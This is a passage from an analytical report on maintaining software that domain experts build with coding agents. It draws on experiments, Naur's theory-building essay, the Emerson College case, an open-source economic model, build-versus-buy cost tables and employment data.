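Borg and colleagues reached a more reassuring result, in the only one of these experiments where people made the later change without AI. It had 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 of them added a feature to a recipe website, about half with AI assistants and half without. In the second phase, the other 75 each received one of these versions at random and had to add a filter for cost per serving without AI.

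Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to complete the task, compared with 173 minutes for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, and the quality of the resulting code was about the same. Developers had no more trouble with AI-assisted code on this task, but completion times varied so much that a sizeable effect is still possible. For code written by habitual AI users, estimates for the next developer range from 45 per cent faster to 32 per cent slower.

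The assistants were also from late 2024, when people mostly used autocomplete and chat. Professional developers read the suggestions, corrected them and knew that someone would judge the code. One participant said he had to remind the AI constantly to follow current practice, and that his 30 years of experience helped him spot poor code. The experiment therefore shows that AI assistance need not produce messy code when a professional supervises it, but a clinic manager who never reads the code can't supervise it that way.

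The two participants whose code scored highest for quality had also used AI to add the most lines, about 3,100 and 10,800, to a program that began with about 2,000. Each part may be easy to read, but the next person has several times as much code to search through, which may make later changes harder. The experiment was too short to measure this effect.

### Repairing or rewriting instead of maintaining

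Agents now build small applications quickly and cheaply, so the manager could have an agent repair the rota program whenever something breaks, or replace it with a new one. If that works, technical debt in the old code hardly matters.

Repair works once someone knows about a fault. The agents in SWE-Maintain left almost all inherited faults in place, but nobody had told them about the faults, and they couldn't see the failing tests. An agent told about a wrong payroll file can probably correct it, but by then the clinic may have paid the wrong wages for three months, and correcting the file won't recover the money.

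Rewriting suits many personal tools. If a script turns emailed leave requests into a list, stores nothing and follows rules that a manager can recite, replacing it loses nothing of value. A rota program that thirty nurses use is different, because a year of use has added things that weren't in the original request.

The most obvious problem with replacing the program is the data. The old program holds past shifts, leave balances and swaps awaiting approval. If the new one organises them differently, the agent has to convert every record, and a mistake could wipe out someone's remaining leave without producing an error message.

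Over the year the manager has also asked for dozens of small corrections, usually after a complaint, and the resulting rules are recorded only in the old program's code and in past conversations with the agent. An agent can read the code, but it can't always tell whether a line that keeps Ben off late shifts on Thursdays reflects a promise to Ben or is left over from last spring. As with errors in spreadsheet formulas, small risks add up: if each of 40 such rules independently has a 2 per cent chance of getting lost, the chance that all of them survive is only 45 per cent.

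Finally, the nurses are used to the current page. They know that grey means unconfirmed and where to tap to request a swap, and some have saved the page on their phones. Even a better layout will cause missed shifts in its first weeks if nurses read it as they read the old one.

The housing project that Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin describe shows how a rebuild can break a basic feature such as sign-in. Sign-in worked in the early prototype, which was made in a few hours of short exchanges with agents. Servera Bondroit then spent weeks refining the requirements before agents built the replacement, in which sign-in failed. This is one person's account of one project, and part of the trouble came from putting the new version online, but few clinic managers would prepare a rewrite as thoroughly.

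A rewrite also saves the agent's time but adds to the time people spend testing. On the teacher's school-trips app, people spent far longer testing than the agent spent building and repairing. A new version would need much of that testing again, because any part might have changed. A small repair puts less of the app at risk, and saved tests can check most of the rest.

Better agents and better records will make rewriting safer. With an up-to-date list of rules, a collection of test cases and a copy of the data in a standard format, an agent could rebuild the program and check the result against the old one. The manager could then treat the code as disposable, but would have to maintain the records instead, because a program rebuilt from a list last updated in March would enforce the rest periods that applied then.

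## Who looks after a tool once others depend on it

An agent can repair the rota program, but someone still has to notice the fault, ask for the repair and check the result. The clinic manager can leave this for a quiet week while the program is a personal tool, but not once thirty nurses plan their childcare around the rota. By then, the manager has in effect taken on a second job maintaining the program.

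### What the owner of a shared tool has to do

The most frequent duty is answering users. A nurse who can't open the rota at seven on a Saturday morning will phone the manager, and so will one who wants to know why the program refused a swap. Someone also has to close a nurse's account on the day the nurse leaves and, if a deputy gets extra rights for a month, withdraw them afterwards. The data needs backups, kept where a fault in the program can't delete them, and someone should occasionally restore one to make sure it works. Someone has to install security updates and pay the hosting bill, even when the manager is on holiday.

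Sick notes are health data, and in the European Union and the UK the clinic would have to report a serious leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. Staff also have a legal right to request a copy of the data the clinic holds about them. To comply, the manager has to know where the data is, including whether any of it went to the company behind the coding agent. Belshaw, in *You can ask AI to write the code*, similarly advises heads of small charities who have AI write their database queries to find out where client data goes and whether they can delete it. He also advises them to keep copies of the queries they rely on and have a plan for recreating them if a vendor changes its prices or goes offline.

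Someone also has to maintain a shared tool after its builder leaves, or retire it properly. Business Quarter's *AI software development creates mounting maintenance costs* (2026) points out that an application may depend on assumptions and data sources that only its builder knows about, so a successor has to investigate before changing anything. CoSN's *Vibe Coding in K–12*, guidance from an American association for school technology leaders, advises schools to ask how they will retire a tool they no longer need. To retire the rota program, the clinic would have to decide which records to keep for pay disputes and which sick notes to delete.

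Few of these duties involve writing code, and an agent can do parts of most of them, such as setting up automatic backups. They are a burden mainly because other people determine when they come up, and they continue for as long as anyone uses the tool. Handover is harder to delegate to an agent because it depends on what the builder knows.

### Naur's view of what programmers produce

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers gain while writing the code. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it takes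 the form it does, and can see how to fit in a requested change.

Naur held that documentation can't replace this understanding. In his example, one group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It worked very well, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group received the full code, extensive design notes and personal advice. Even so, several of their main proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the notes discussed at length, and would have destroyed its power and simplicity. The original programmers spotted these cases immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

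Naur argues that a good change depends on seeing how the new demand resembles something the program already does, and that no set of rules can capture that resemblance. He therefore considers a program alive as long as people who have its theory control the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, so its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

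Naur thought it impossible to recover the theory from documents alone. He argued that a new team would do better to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. Agents have now made such a rewrite easy, but the new team would still have to learn how the clinic works.

### When nobody has read the code

The manager knows what the rota program must do and why, but not how those reasons connect to the code, such as which part keeps Ben off late shifts on Thursdays. The manager has never read the code, and the agent's session is over. By Naur's standard, the program might therefore be dead on the day of its release, but that seems too harsh given what the manager does know.

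*Skills for the future software profession* (2026), which draws on a roundtable discussion, treats it as a workable division of labour for agents to hold the knowledge of software while people hold the knowledge of the organisation. Naur would probably object that the theory of a program lies in matching one to the other. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) gives the division some support. Its interviews suggest that the theory of a scientific program develops between people who know different things, such as the science, the software and how to run it, as they work together on the code, so one person doesn't have to hold all of it. But an agent, unlike those people, usually can't remember last month's conversation and has to rely on whatever records it can read.

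Those records are much better than they were in 1985. If the manager saves every conversation with the agent, the file will contain the reasons for many of the changes, and a new agent can read it and all the code in minutes. It won't contain anything the manager took for granted. Naur's argument rests on reasoning and a few cases from experience. The experiments in which agents extended existing code tested whether the changes worked, not whether anyone understood the program. How far an agent can replace the original programmers is therefore still unknown.

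Recent papers use the term "cognitive debt" for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that AI speeds this up, because people may accept generated code without forming the partial picture of how it works that they would get from writing even messy code themselves. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners, the loss can go unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. The practitioners also described AI as a way to regain understanding, because it can explain unfamiliar code. This helps the clinic manager less than it helps a programmer, who can compare the explanation with the code.

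*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that debt in AI-generated code often goes unnoticed until someone other than the prompter has to extend the system, as the manager's successor would. It adds that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. Much of the existing evidence comes from settings quite unlike the clinic. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites a study of 54 people writing essays, in which those who used ChatGPT felt the least ownership of their text. It also cites an analysis of 621 student diaries, which found that students accepted code without understanding how it worked.

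### Seven applications at Emerson College

One of the best-described attempts to keep such software running is at Emerson College in Boston. In *Vibe Coding in Production*, Basgen and Frain (2026) report that the college now runs seven applications built with Claude, and that they have not read the code.

They began in autumn 2025 with account management. The help desk regularly received requests, such as restoring a graduate's disabled account, that required broad access to several systems and knowledge of many exceptions. Student employees couldn't handle these, so senior staff did, and requests made at night or at weekends often waited. The new system connects more than twenty applications and lets students do dozens of such tasks within set limits. Basgen and Frain calculate that it saved $52,754 in vendor costs in the first few months.

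The next system, GRID, brought together floor plans, leases and utility bills that had been scattered across spreadsheets, old systems and paper files. Commercial products existed, but Emerson has fewer than thirty buildings and would have paid for many features it didn't need. The two systems cost about $1,000 in AI subscriptions and took a few months of work, according to the abstract of a conference talk, *How AI Coding Changes IT* (Basgen and Frain, 2026). The $52,754 is a saving on vendors only, before subtracting the builders' time and the later cost of maintaining the systems.

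Several of Emerson's arrangements address an owner's duties. Before any coding, the builder writes a plan that states what the system is and isn't, whom it serves and what would count as success. Basgen and Frain call this plan the doctrine. The builder adds major architectural decisions to it as they arise and gives it to the agent in later conversations, so that new choices don't contradict old ones. All the applications share one environment that provides login, logging and version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. The environment also gives the agent standing instructions about the college's systems and conventions.

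Basgen and Frain write that these conventions let a second vibe coder quickly get to know an unfamiliar project. The agent can also explain a component or trace a decision back to the session in which someone made it. In Naur's terms, the college is trying to store as much of the theory as it can outside the builders' heads. The builders themselves report that this works, and their oldest system was about a year old at most when they wrote. A stronger test would be whether someone else could adapt GRID to a new kind of lease after both builders had left.

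They say that when the agent replaces a piece of code, the old piece stays in the program until someone removes it. The next agent may then mistake the unused version for the current one. Bad architecture also persists until someone criticises it rigorously. Removing old code and criticising the architecture both require a person who suspects that something is wrong while everything still appears to work.

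Basgen is Emerson's vice-president for technology and facilities, and Frain is assistant vice-president for IT security and infrastructure, although the conference programme calls them "two non-developers". They are domain experts in that each system they built deals with work they are responsible for, but the account system's domain is IT itself. They knew to treat the generated code as flawed and to limit what it could do, and they had the authority to connect it to the college's login system. A nurse or a teacher would have neither advantage. Emerson is therefore good evidence that people with an IT department's knowledge and infrastructure can run shared software without reading its code, but weak evidence that domain experts can do so unaided.

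### Tools without that support

Brent Roose (2026), a web developer, tells an anecdote in his blog post *Artifical Debt* about a cousin who had vibe coded an application for the local basketball club. A year later, it stopped working two days before an important game, which apparently couldn't go ahead without it. The cousin didn't know how to fix it, and prompting the agent hadn't helped, so the cousin called Roose. He wasn't willing to debug an unfamiliar program in so little time and could only suggest trying another agent.

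Roose says he is unsure of the details, and he doesn't say what had broken or whether the club played. A better model might have fixed the fault in minutes, but the story still shows a limit to repairing tools as they break. The cousin knew about the fault but had nobody to turn to when the agent failed. The club had also relied on the application for a year without arranging a substitute, though a paper copy of whatever the game required might have been enough.

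Evidence on how often organisations face such problems comes mainly from companies that sell a remedy. Appian, which sells software for automating business processes, commissioned the research company Censuswide to survey 200 senior IT leaders and AI decision-makers at large British businesses between 21 and 30 October 2026. *New Survey Uncovers an "Aloneware" Crisis* (2026) announced the results. "Aloneware" is Appian's word for applications that people build in isolation and that the wider organisation then struggles to understand, connect or maintain.

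According to Business Quarter, 71 per cent of respondents said that AI-assisted applications were faster to build but took longer to bring into production. This fits the weak-link argument, although it doesn't show whether the whole process became slower or faster. Seventy-nine per cent said that at least a tenth of their innovation budget went on isolated applications. That spending covers developing the applications as well as integrating, maintaining and repairing them, so it doesn't measure upkeep alone.

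Other results are forecasts, although the headline, *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion*, presents the rise in debt as fact (Shepherd, 2026). Ninety-six per cent of respondents expected AI-built applications to increase their organisation's technical debt, and more than half expected deployment, support and maintenance to take up at least a fifth of the innovation budget within two years.

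The survey calls for caution because Appian has a commercial interest, as Business Quarter also warns, and because nobody audited the budgets. The respondents were IT leaders, who hear about a tool when it breaks or needs a connection to another system, but may never hear about a spreadsheet replacement that saves a nurse two hours a week. The survey also covers software built by professional developers, so it doesn't show what tools built by domain experts cost. It is reasonable evidence that IT leaders are worried, but not that upkeep costs more than the tools are worth.

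### Non-programmers build and engineers govern

In her essay *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, Rachel Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, proposes giving every builder the kind of support that Emerson's had. People who aren't engineers would create tools, agents would write and test the code, and engineers would provide the platforms, guardrails and working practices that keep the results safe.

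Laycock describes executives who build an application over a weekend and then ask why their engineers aren't ten times faster. The application is real software and may solve a real problem. But once a business depends on it, people need to know whether it would pass an audit, what happens when a component fails, and whether someone else could understand it in two years' time. Laycock thinks these questions come up during building only if an experienced engineer is in the room. The scarce resource is then the judgement of when a program is safe to rely on, and engineers can apply that judgement more widely by building it into a platform than by writing each feature themselves.

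The table applies this division to the clinic.

| Duty | What engineers can build into a platform | What stays with the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Answering users | Alerts when a tool stops working | Explaining the rules and correcting wrong shifts |
| Access | Staff logins that close when someone leaves | Deciding who may see and change what |
| Backups | Automatic copies and practice restores | Checking that the restored rota makes sense |
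| Updates | Security fixes for standard components | Rerunning the saved test cases afterwards |
| Legal compliance | Approved storage and a record of who opened what | Collecting only the data the rota needs |
| Handover | One place for the code, the plan and past decisions | Teaching a successor how the clinic works |

The work in the middle column is mostly the same for every tool, so a few engineers could do it once for hundreds of builders. The work in the last column depends on the clinic, and an engineer couldn't do it without asking the manager. Some organisations already offer a platform. The University of California San Diego's TritonAI programme runs AI models on the university's own computers and lets people on campus build their own AI tools, according to Campus Technology's *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego* (2026). Running the models locally can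 also keep sensitive data from going to an outside company.

Laycock calls it an "antipattern" for people to build things and throw them to engineers to fix. Discouraging this protects the engineers' time, but the nurses still have no rota on Saturday morning if the manager can't read the code and the agent can't find the fault. An organisation would have to decide in advance which tools engineers will fix, and tell users of the others what to do when a tool fails. Laycock's essay is also an opinion from a company that sells engineering expertise, and it doesn't measure how well the arrangement works.

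### Whether this brings back the queue for IT

Many people build their own tools to avoid waiting for the IT department. Basgen and Frain describe a backlog of problems that will never become projects, because they are too specific for a commercial product or too far down the priority list. Belshaw welcomes the chance to turn a problem into working software without "technical gatekeeping". If engineers have to approve every tool, people will have to wait again, this time for approval of programs they have already built.

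*What to Do When Everyone's Vibe Coding*, by michaelbydesign, describes a small request that waits a week for the team's next work period, takes up to two weeks to complete, and may need a couple more weeks before the organisation allows changes to its live systems. In many organisations, even the first three weeks would be fast. Faced with that delay, a nurse manager who built a tool in an afternoon would be tempted to share the link without telling the team.

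How much of this delay returns depends on what the engineers review. Suppose that staff at a hospital build ten tools a week and the one engineer assigned to them can examine two. If every tool needs the engineer's review, the queue grows by eight a week. If the platform's automatic checks can clear nine out of ten, only one tool a week reaches the engineer and no queue forms. In Laycock's version, unlike ordinary approval, the engineers work mainly on the platform, so their workload doesn't have to grow with every new tool.

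Someone still has to decide how much review each tool needs. CoSN distinguishes between a teacher testing a classroom timer with made-up data and one launching an app that collects pupils' names, answers and grades. It recommends giving teachers a simple way to ask whether they can use a tool, and warns against an approval process that is unclear or too burdensome. It also advises schools to make clear that making a tool yourself doesn't exempt it from review. By this test, the rota program would need an engineer's attention as soon as it held sick notes, while a version with only names and shifts might need only automatic checks. So the objection is strongest for tools with sensitive data, where some delay is probably worth it.

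A small, independent clinic may have no engineers. It could rent a platform, but it would still keep some duties itself, as Lovable's position on the security of its customers' data shows. The clinic would do well to start with tools it could go without for a week.

### The people who maintain the components

Even a well-run platform depends on people outside the organisation. The rota program would probably contain many open-source components, which anyone may use and change for free. Their maintainers, often volunteers, fix faults, answer questions and review other people's contributions. Many gain reputation, job offers or customers for a paid product when users visit their websites. When an agent chooses and installs a component, the manager may never learn its name or visit its website.

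Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of what might follow. Users choose a package, then decide whether to use it directly or through an agent. The share who use an agent is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

Here ζ is the productivity of using the package through an agent relative to using it directly, and θ measures how readily people switch between the two. If θ is 3 and using the package through an agent is a third more productive, about 70 per cent of users do so.

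When agents account for 70 per cent of use in the model, they make new software about 12 per cent cheaper to develop, which encourages people to start projects. But maintainers earn a return only from direct users, so the average return per user falls by 70 per cent. The table shows results calculated from the model's formulas at this share, using the values that Koren and colleagues prefer (θ = 3).

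| Change from a world without agents | Only developers use agents | Users of the packages do too |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | 0 | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The middle column shows the short run, in which users still visit the maintainers' sites. The last column shows the long run under the traditional way of rewarding maintainers. For as many projects to start as before, the average return per user could fall by only about 11 per cent. Either people who work through agents would have to bring in at least 84 per cent as much as direct users, or maintainers would have to get at least 84 per cent of their income from sources that don't depend on how people use the package, such as foundation grants.

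All of this is theory, and the 70 per cent fall in shared packages follows directly from the assumption that agent users bring maintainers nothing. The model also doesn't let agents reduce the cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining a project. In the model, the number of shared packages is proportional to the return per user divided by that cost. If agents cut both by 70 per cent, the number wouldn't fall, though average quality would. Koren and colleagues took their figure for how easily users switch between packages from research on video games. They acknowledge that better estimates of such quantities are essential, and that the model leaves out differences between widely used infrastructure and visible applications.

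The paper also cites observations that fit its central assumption. Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, have risen steadily, but its creator reports that visits to its documentation have fallen about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue has fallen close to 80 per cent. This is one company, and other things may have hurt its sales. Stronger evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Earlier research that Koren and colleagues cite found that activity there fell by about 25 per cent in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to similar sites whose users had limited access to it. That research measured an effect on engagement, but it doesn't show that maintainers have stopped working.

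Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, combined GitHub's private records of Copilot use with public project data from 2021 and 2022. They compared projects that used Copilot with an estimate of how those projects would have developed without it, based on projects that didn't use it. Code contributions rose by 5.9 per cent, partly because 3.4 per cent more developers took part. But the time needed to integrate each contribution rose by 8 per cent, as more people joined longer discussions. On balance, projects still merged more code in good time.

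The extra coordination was greater for code from occasional contributors than for code from core developers, who control the project and decide what to accept. Occasional contributors also increased their output less. Song and colleagues suggest that these contributors know less about a project's history and direction, so their code needs more discussion. This resembles Naur's compiler case, with the core developers in place of the original programmers.

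The growth that Song and colleagues measured doesn't refute the long-run prediction, because in 2021 and 2022 Copilot was an autocomplete tool for people who already programmed, which resembles the model's short run. The 8 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much work agents now create for maintainers. Koren and colleagues cite the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who said that a fifth of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI output. Volunteers spent hours checking reports of flaws that didn't exist.

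Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use their packages, much as Spotify pays musicians. Agents already identify the packages they install, so counting each package's use would be fairly easy, but the companies would have to agree to pay.

If the maintainer of a component stops working on it, the rota program will keep working and look the same, but the next security flaw in that component may never be fixed. A platform team could switch to another component or have an agent maintain a copy. The manager working alone would first have to find out that the program contains the component.

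## Whether organisations build instead of buying or hiring

Backups, updates and users' questions take someone's time whether an organisation builds its software or buys it. A software company spreads the cost of this work over all its customers, but an organisation that builds its own tool bears the whole cost. Coding agents have made the first version much cheaper to write, so organisations might now build tools they would once have bought. They might also manage with fewer developers. Public data on spending and jobs show less change than the growth in code suggests, partly because they leave out most tools people build for their own workplace.

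### The cost of each choice

Malo and colleagues write the comparison as two sums. Buying a tool for T months costs

C(buy) = p₁ + … + p_T + I + A + S

where p is the price for each month, I is the cost of connecting the tool to other systems, A is the cost of administering it, and S is the cost of being locked in to one vendor. Building costs

C(build) = B + V + M + (h₁ + m₁) + … + (h_T + m_T) + λF

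B is the cost of writing the program, V the cost of verifying it and M the cost of moving over from the old system. Hosting (h) and maintenance (m) are monthly costs, and λF is the expected cost of failure. Building makes sense if it costs less than buying, after adjusting for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust.

Malo and colleagues give no estimates for these costs, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten of the clinic's staff use a commercial program for booking rooms and equipment, at $30 a month each. An agent could build a program with just the functions they use, and someone whose time costs $60 an hour would maintain it. The table shows the costs in dollars over three years.

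| Cost | Buy | Build, 3 hours of upkeep a month | Build, 4 hours of upkeep a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | 10,800 | – | – |
| Writing the program | – | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Verification | – | 900 | 900 |
| Migration | – | 300 | 300 |
| Hosting | – | 540 | 540 |
| Expected failure | – | 500 | 500 |
| Upkeep | – | 6,480 | 8,640 |
| Total | 10,800 | 9,920 | 12,080 |

Building saves the clinic $880 compared with buying if upkeep takes three hours a month, but costs $1,280 more if it takes four. The choice therefore depends on upkeep. Even if the agent wrote the program for free, saving another $1,200, building would still cost $80 more than buying at four hours a month.

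The other costs can also determine whether building is cheaper than buying. The teacher in Bucharest and her co-author spent more than 56 hours testing her school-trips app and reporting faults, which would cost more than $3,360 at $60 an hour. With that much verification, building would cost more than buying even with three hours of upkeep. The $500 for failure could represent a 5 per cent chance of losing $10,000. If the chance were 15 per cent, buying would again be cheaper.

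The example sets the costs of integration, administration and lock-in at zero. Including them would favour building, since every $1,000 would pay for almost half an hour more upkeep a month. Having more users would also favour building. Thirty subscriptions would cost $32,400 over three years, so upkeep could take about 13 hours a month before building cost more than buying, although thirty people would also ask more questions and request more changes.

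The vendor could respond by lowering its price. At $27 a month per person, the subscription would cost $9,720, slightly less than building with three hours of upkeep. The clinic would keep buying, but would pay less because it had the option to build. Malo and colleagues suggest that vendors may face this price pressure before they lose any sales.

Upkeep is easy to overlook because nobody is billed for it. If the clinic manager spends three hours a month working on the program in the evenings, that is 108 hours over three years. An organisation that leaves out this time and compares the subscription only with the hosting bill and the agent's fees will almost always find building cheaper.

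Developers also seem to use AI less to run software than to write it. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of those developing with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, 61 per cent to debug, and only 20 per cent to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems in use. Debugging is part of maintenance, so AI already saves some maintenance time.

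### More public software

Malo and colleagues looked for signs that people are building more, including the number of new packages, the reusable components programmers publish in online registries. On PyPI, the main registry for the language Python, yearly growth in new packages fell from 26 per cent before ChatGPT to 1 per cent in the two years after its release. It rose to 23 per cent after coding agents arrived in February 2025. On crates.io, the registry for the language Rust, growth went from 39 to 19 to 123 per cent over the same periods. GitHub gained 67 per cent more new public repositories in twelve months than in the previous twelve.

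The timing of the growth matches the arrival of coding agents only loosely. On PyPI, growth only returned to roughly its earlier rate. The researchers tested each month from August 2024 to August 2025 as the turning point. The best fit for PyPI was August 2024, half a year before the first coding agents, and the best fit for crates.io was August 2025. Spam and changes in the registries' rules may also have affected the counts.

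A public package rarely replaces a commercial product, so the researchers also counted repositories that describe themselves as an "open source alternative". In 2022 there were 3.3 of these for every 100,000 new repositories, and in the latest twelve months there were 11.9. For 12 commercial products chosen in advance, the researchers found 575 open-source candidates, a third of them created since February 2025. This total is an upper limit, because they matched candidates for some products partly by keyword. Many of the new candidates were alternatives to narrow tools, as the researchers' cost comparison would predict. For example, all six candidates for Screen Studio, a screen recorder, date from the agent period.

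An organisation that adopts one of these projects avoids most of the work of writing a program but depends on the project's maintainers. In a small sample, the newer alternatives had a median of four contributors, compared with 167 for those that existed before ChatGPT. Older projects have had longer to attract contributors, so the newer ones may catch up, but for now many would struggle if one or two people left.

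### Twelve applications in twelve days

The Craft suite, a set of 12 applications modelled on commercial products including Photoshop, Word, Excel and AutoCAD, is an extreme case of building quickly. The open-source project ArtCraft created the repositories between 30 September and 7 October 2026. Malo and colleagues examined the suite's first 12 days of public development, during which it received 11,760 commits and grew to 2.6 million lines of code with 30,928 test functions. At least 61 per cent of the commits credited an AI tool.

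The makers rate their own applications a median of 50 per cent ready for real work, with ratings ranging from 38 per cent for the AutoCAD replacement to 62 per cent for the Illustrator one. The makers label nine applications "alpha" and the other three "pre-alpha", both terms for early test versions. The remaining work may take much longer than the work done so far, because it includes the unusual cases and the connections to other systems that agents handle least reliably.

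Twelve days may also understate the work. Several repositories contain commits from before their creation date, so the makers brought in earlier work. The applications were also not the work of one customer alone, since 876 outsiders proposed changes and 2,075 reported problems. The release files were downloaded more than four million times, but that number includes automatic updates and is a poor measure of how many people use the applications.

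Building the Craft suite is harder in one respect than what most organisations would attempt, because the suite is meant to reproduce whole products rather than the few functions a customer uses. But a firm would also have to keep its version running for years, and nobody yet knows how well the Craft suite can be maintained for that long.

### What American companies spend

If building were replacing buying on a large scale, companies' spending should shift. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis divides private investment in software into packaged programs, custom programs that outside firms write, and programs that companies write in-house. Malo and colleagues report the packaged and in-house shares, and custom programs make up the rest.

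| Share of US software investment (%) | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged | 46.3 | 49.6 |
| Custom | 39.7 | 37.1 |
| In-house | 14.0 | 13.3 |

The in-house share fell, whereas a move towards building should raise it. But the bureau values in-house software by what companies pay their developers. That value stays the same if the same developers build twice as much with agents, and it excludes a rota program built by a nurse manager, who isn't a developer. A company could replace several subscriptions with home-made tools, let a developer go and appear to have invested less in its own software.

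The data also stop at the end of 2025, less than a year after the first coding agents appeared and before most of the current models. Because the shares are measured in dollars, the packaged share could rise just because vendors charged more. The table is therefore good evidence against a large, early switch to hiring developers to build in-house, but it provides almost no evidence about tools made by domain experts.

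Other signs of demand look healthy. The consultancy Deloitte finds that the market for business software is still growing, although investors worry about it. Malo and colleagues tracked commercial tools that Mac users install through Homebrew, a program popular with developers. Yearly installs of Postman, which programmers use to test connections between systems, more than doubled between 2019 and 2026. Installs of Bruno, an open-source alternative, rose from almost nothing to 54 per cent of Postman's, so a free rival can gain users without the paid product losing them. But Bruno is older than ChatGPT, and it isn't known how much agents contributed to its later growth.

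Freelancers are having a harder time. On the marketplace Fiverr, the number of active buyers fell 21.9 per cent in a year, and its managers partly blamed AI. On Upwork, a larger rival, active clients fell by only 4.1 per cent. A small business that once paid a freelancer a few hundred dollars for a simple tool may well now build its own. However, both sites also sell design, translation and other services, and their figures don't separate software from the rest.

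### Two surveys about building and buying

Surveys can cover private tools that never reach a public repository. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-two per cent said their organisation had passed up a software product or feature at least once because it could build its own with coding agents.

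The share was highest in technology (41 per cent) and healthcare providers and insurers (39 per cent), and lowest in the public and social sector (17 per cent). The healthcare figure would be encouraging for the clinic, but it is based on 47 respondents, so the true share could easily be from a quarter to a half.

Respondents could answer "yes" if their organisation had built even one feature instead of buying it. A company that built one small report and kept all its subscriptions therefore counts the same as one that cancelled half of them. McKinsey didn't ask how much money the organisations saved or whether anyone still used the tools. About 70 per cent of the respondents who used AI in their own work were executives or senior managers, who are well placed to know about a purchasing decision but may never hear how the replacement turned out. McKinsey also advises companies on adopting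 AI, and it put the question only to people whose organisations already used AI regularly.

The survey also suggests that building a lot with agents can become expensive, even when each program is cheap. Tinkoff and colleagues define "high performers" as the 6 per cent of respondents who credit AI with at least 5 per cent of their organisation's operating profit and call its value significant. Nearly half of these had forgone a purchase, compared with 31 per cent of the others. High performers were also about three times as likely to say that operating costs had limited their use of coding agents.

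In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of developers, 77.3 per cent of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house wrote small scripts and 63 per cent made internal tools for their team, according to Malo and colleagues. Only 18.6 per cent said they were replacing paid vendors. So most in-house building seems to add tools that nobody sold or that weren't worth buying, like the systems at Emerson College for problems too small or specific for a commercial product.

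The two results need not conflict, but it would be wrong to average them, because McKinsey asked about organisations and Stack Overflow about individuals. If a firm had ten in-house builders, each with an independent 18.6 per cent chance of replacing a vendor, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one was doing so. A firm can also decide against a new purchase without replacing any vendor it already pays. Neither result shows a trend, because neither has a comparable figure from an earlier year.

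Neither survey asked who built the tools. Stack Overflow's respondents are mostly developers, and McKinsey's "in-house" could mean a software team, a nurse manager or both together. The results are therefore better evidence about organisations that have developers than about domain experts working alone.

Malo and colleagues propose ways to check later whether building is displacing purchases. If it is, more than 18.6 per cent of in-house builders should say by 2028 that they are replacing vendors, and by 2031 the most exposed vendors should be losing seats or cutting prices relative to others. If agents keep improving but these figures stay flat, customers must have been paying mainly for something other than code, such as support, reliability or someone to hold responsible.

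### Jobs for developers

An organisation can also use agents to do the same work with fewer developers. By August 2026, total employment at US software publishers had fallen less than 2 per cent from its November 2022 peak, to 652,900, according to the same paper. That count includes salespeople and accountants, however, and leaves out developers at banks, hospitals and other employers.

Job advertisements have changed far more. An index of US software postings on the job site Indeed rose from 100 in February 2020 to 233.9 in February 2022. It had fallen to 142.5 when ChatGPT came out that November, and was 78.3 in early October 2026, 16 per cent higher than in January 2025. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that postings for all occupations fell by 7 per cent over nearly the same period. Demand for developers has therefore been recovering while agents have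 become able to do much of their coding, though it remains well below its earlier level.

According to the article's subheading, AI is "locking out everyone except the experts". Part of the evidence is that senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. But senior roles already made up 69.3 per cent of all software postings in early 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the site's research arm. If both figures define "senior" in the same way, senior postings grew only about as fast as the rest. Many beginners were already unable to find work in the field before this recovery, and the recovery has not changed that.

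Indeed Hiring Lab also found that jobs with AI in the title, some of which were also senior roles, made up 37 per cent of the growth. By April 2026, more than 47 per cent of software postings mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). Employers who mention AI may want anything from someone to build AI systems to someone willing to use a coding agent.

Employment figures give stronger evidence of a problem for young developers. According to Tech Times UK, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024. Across all occupations exposed to AI, employment in that age group fell by 16 per cent, while it grew in most older groups. This is what one would expect if agents took over the simple tasks that companies used to give to beginners, while experienced people still judged when code is safe to rely on.

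### Interest rates and taxes

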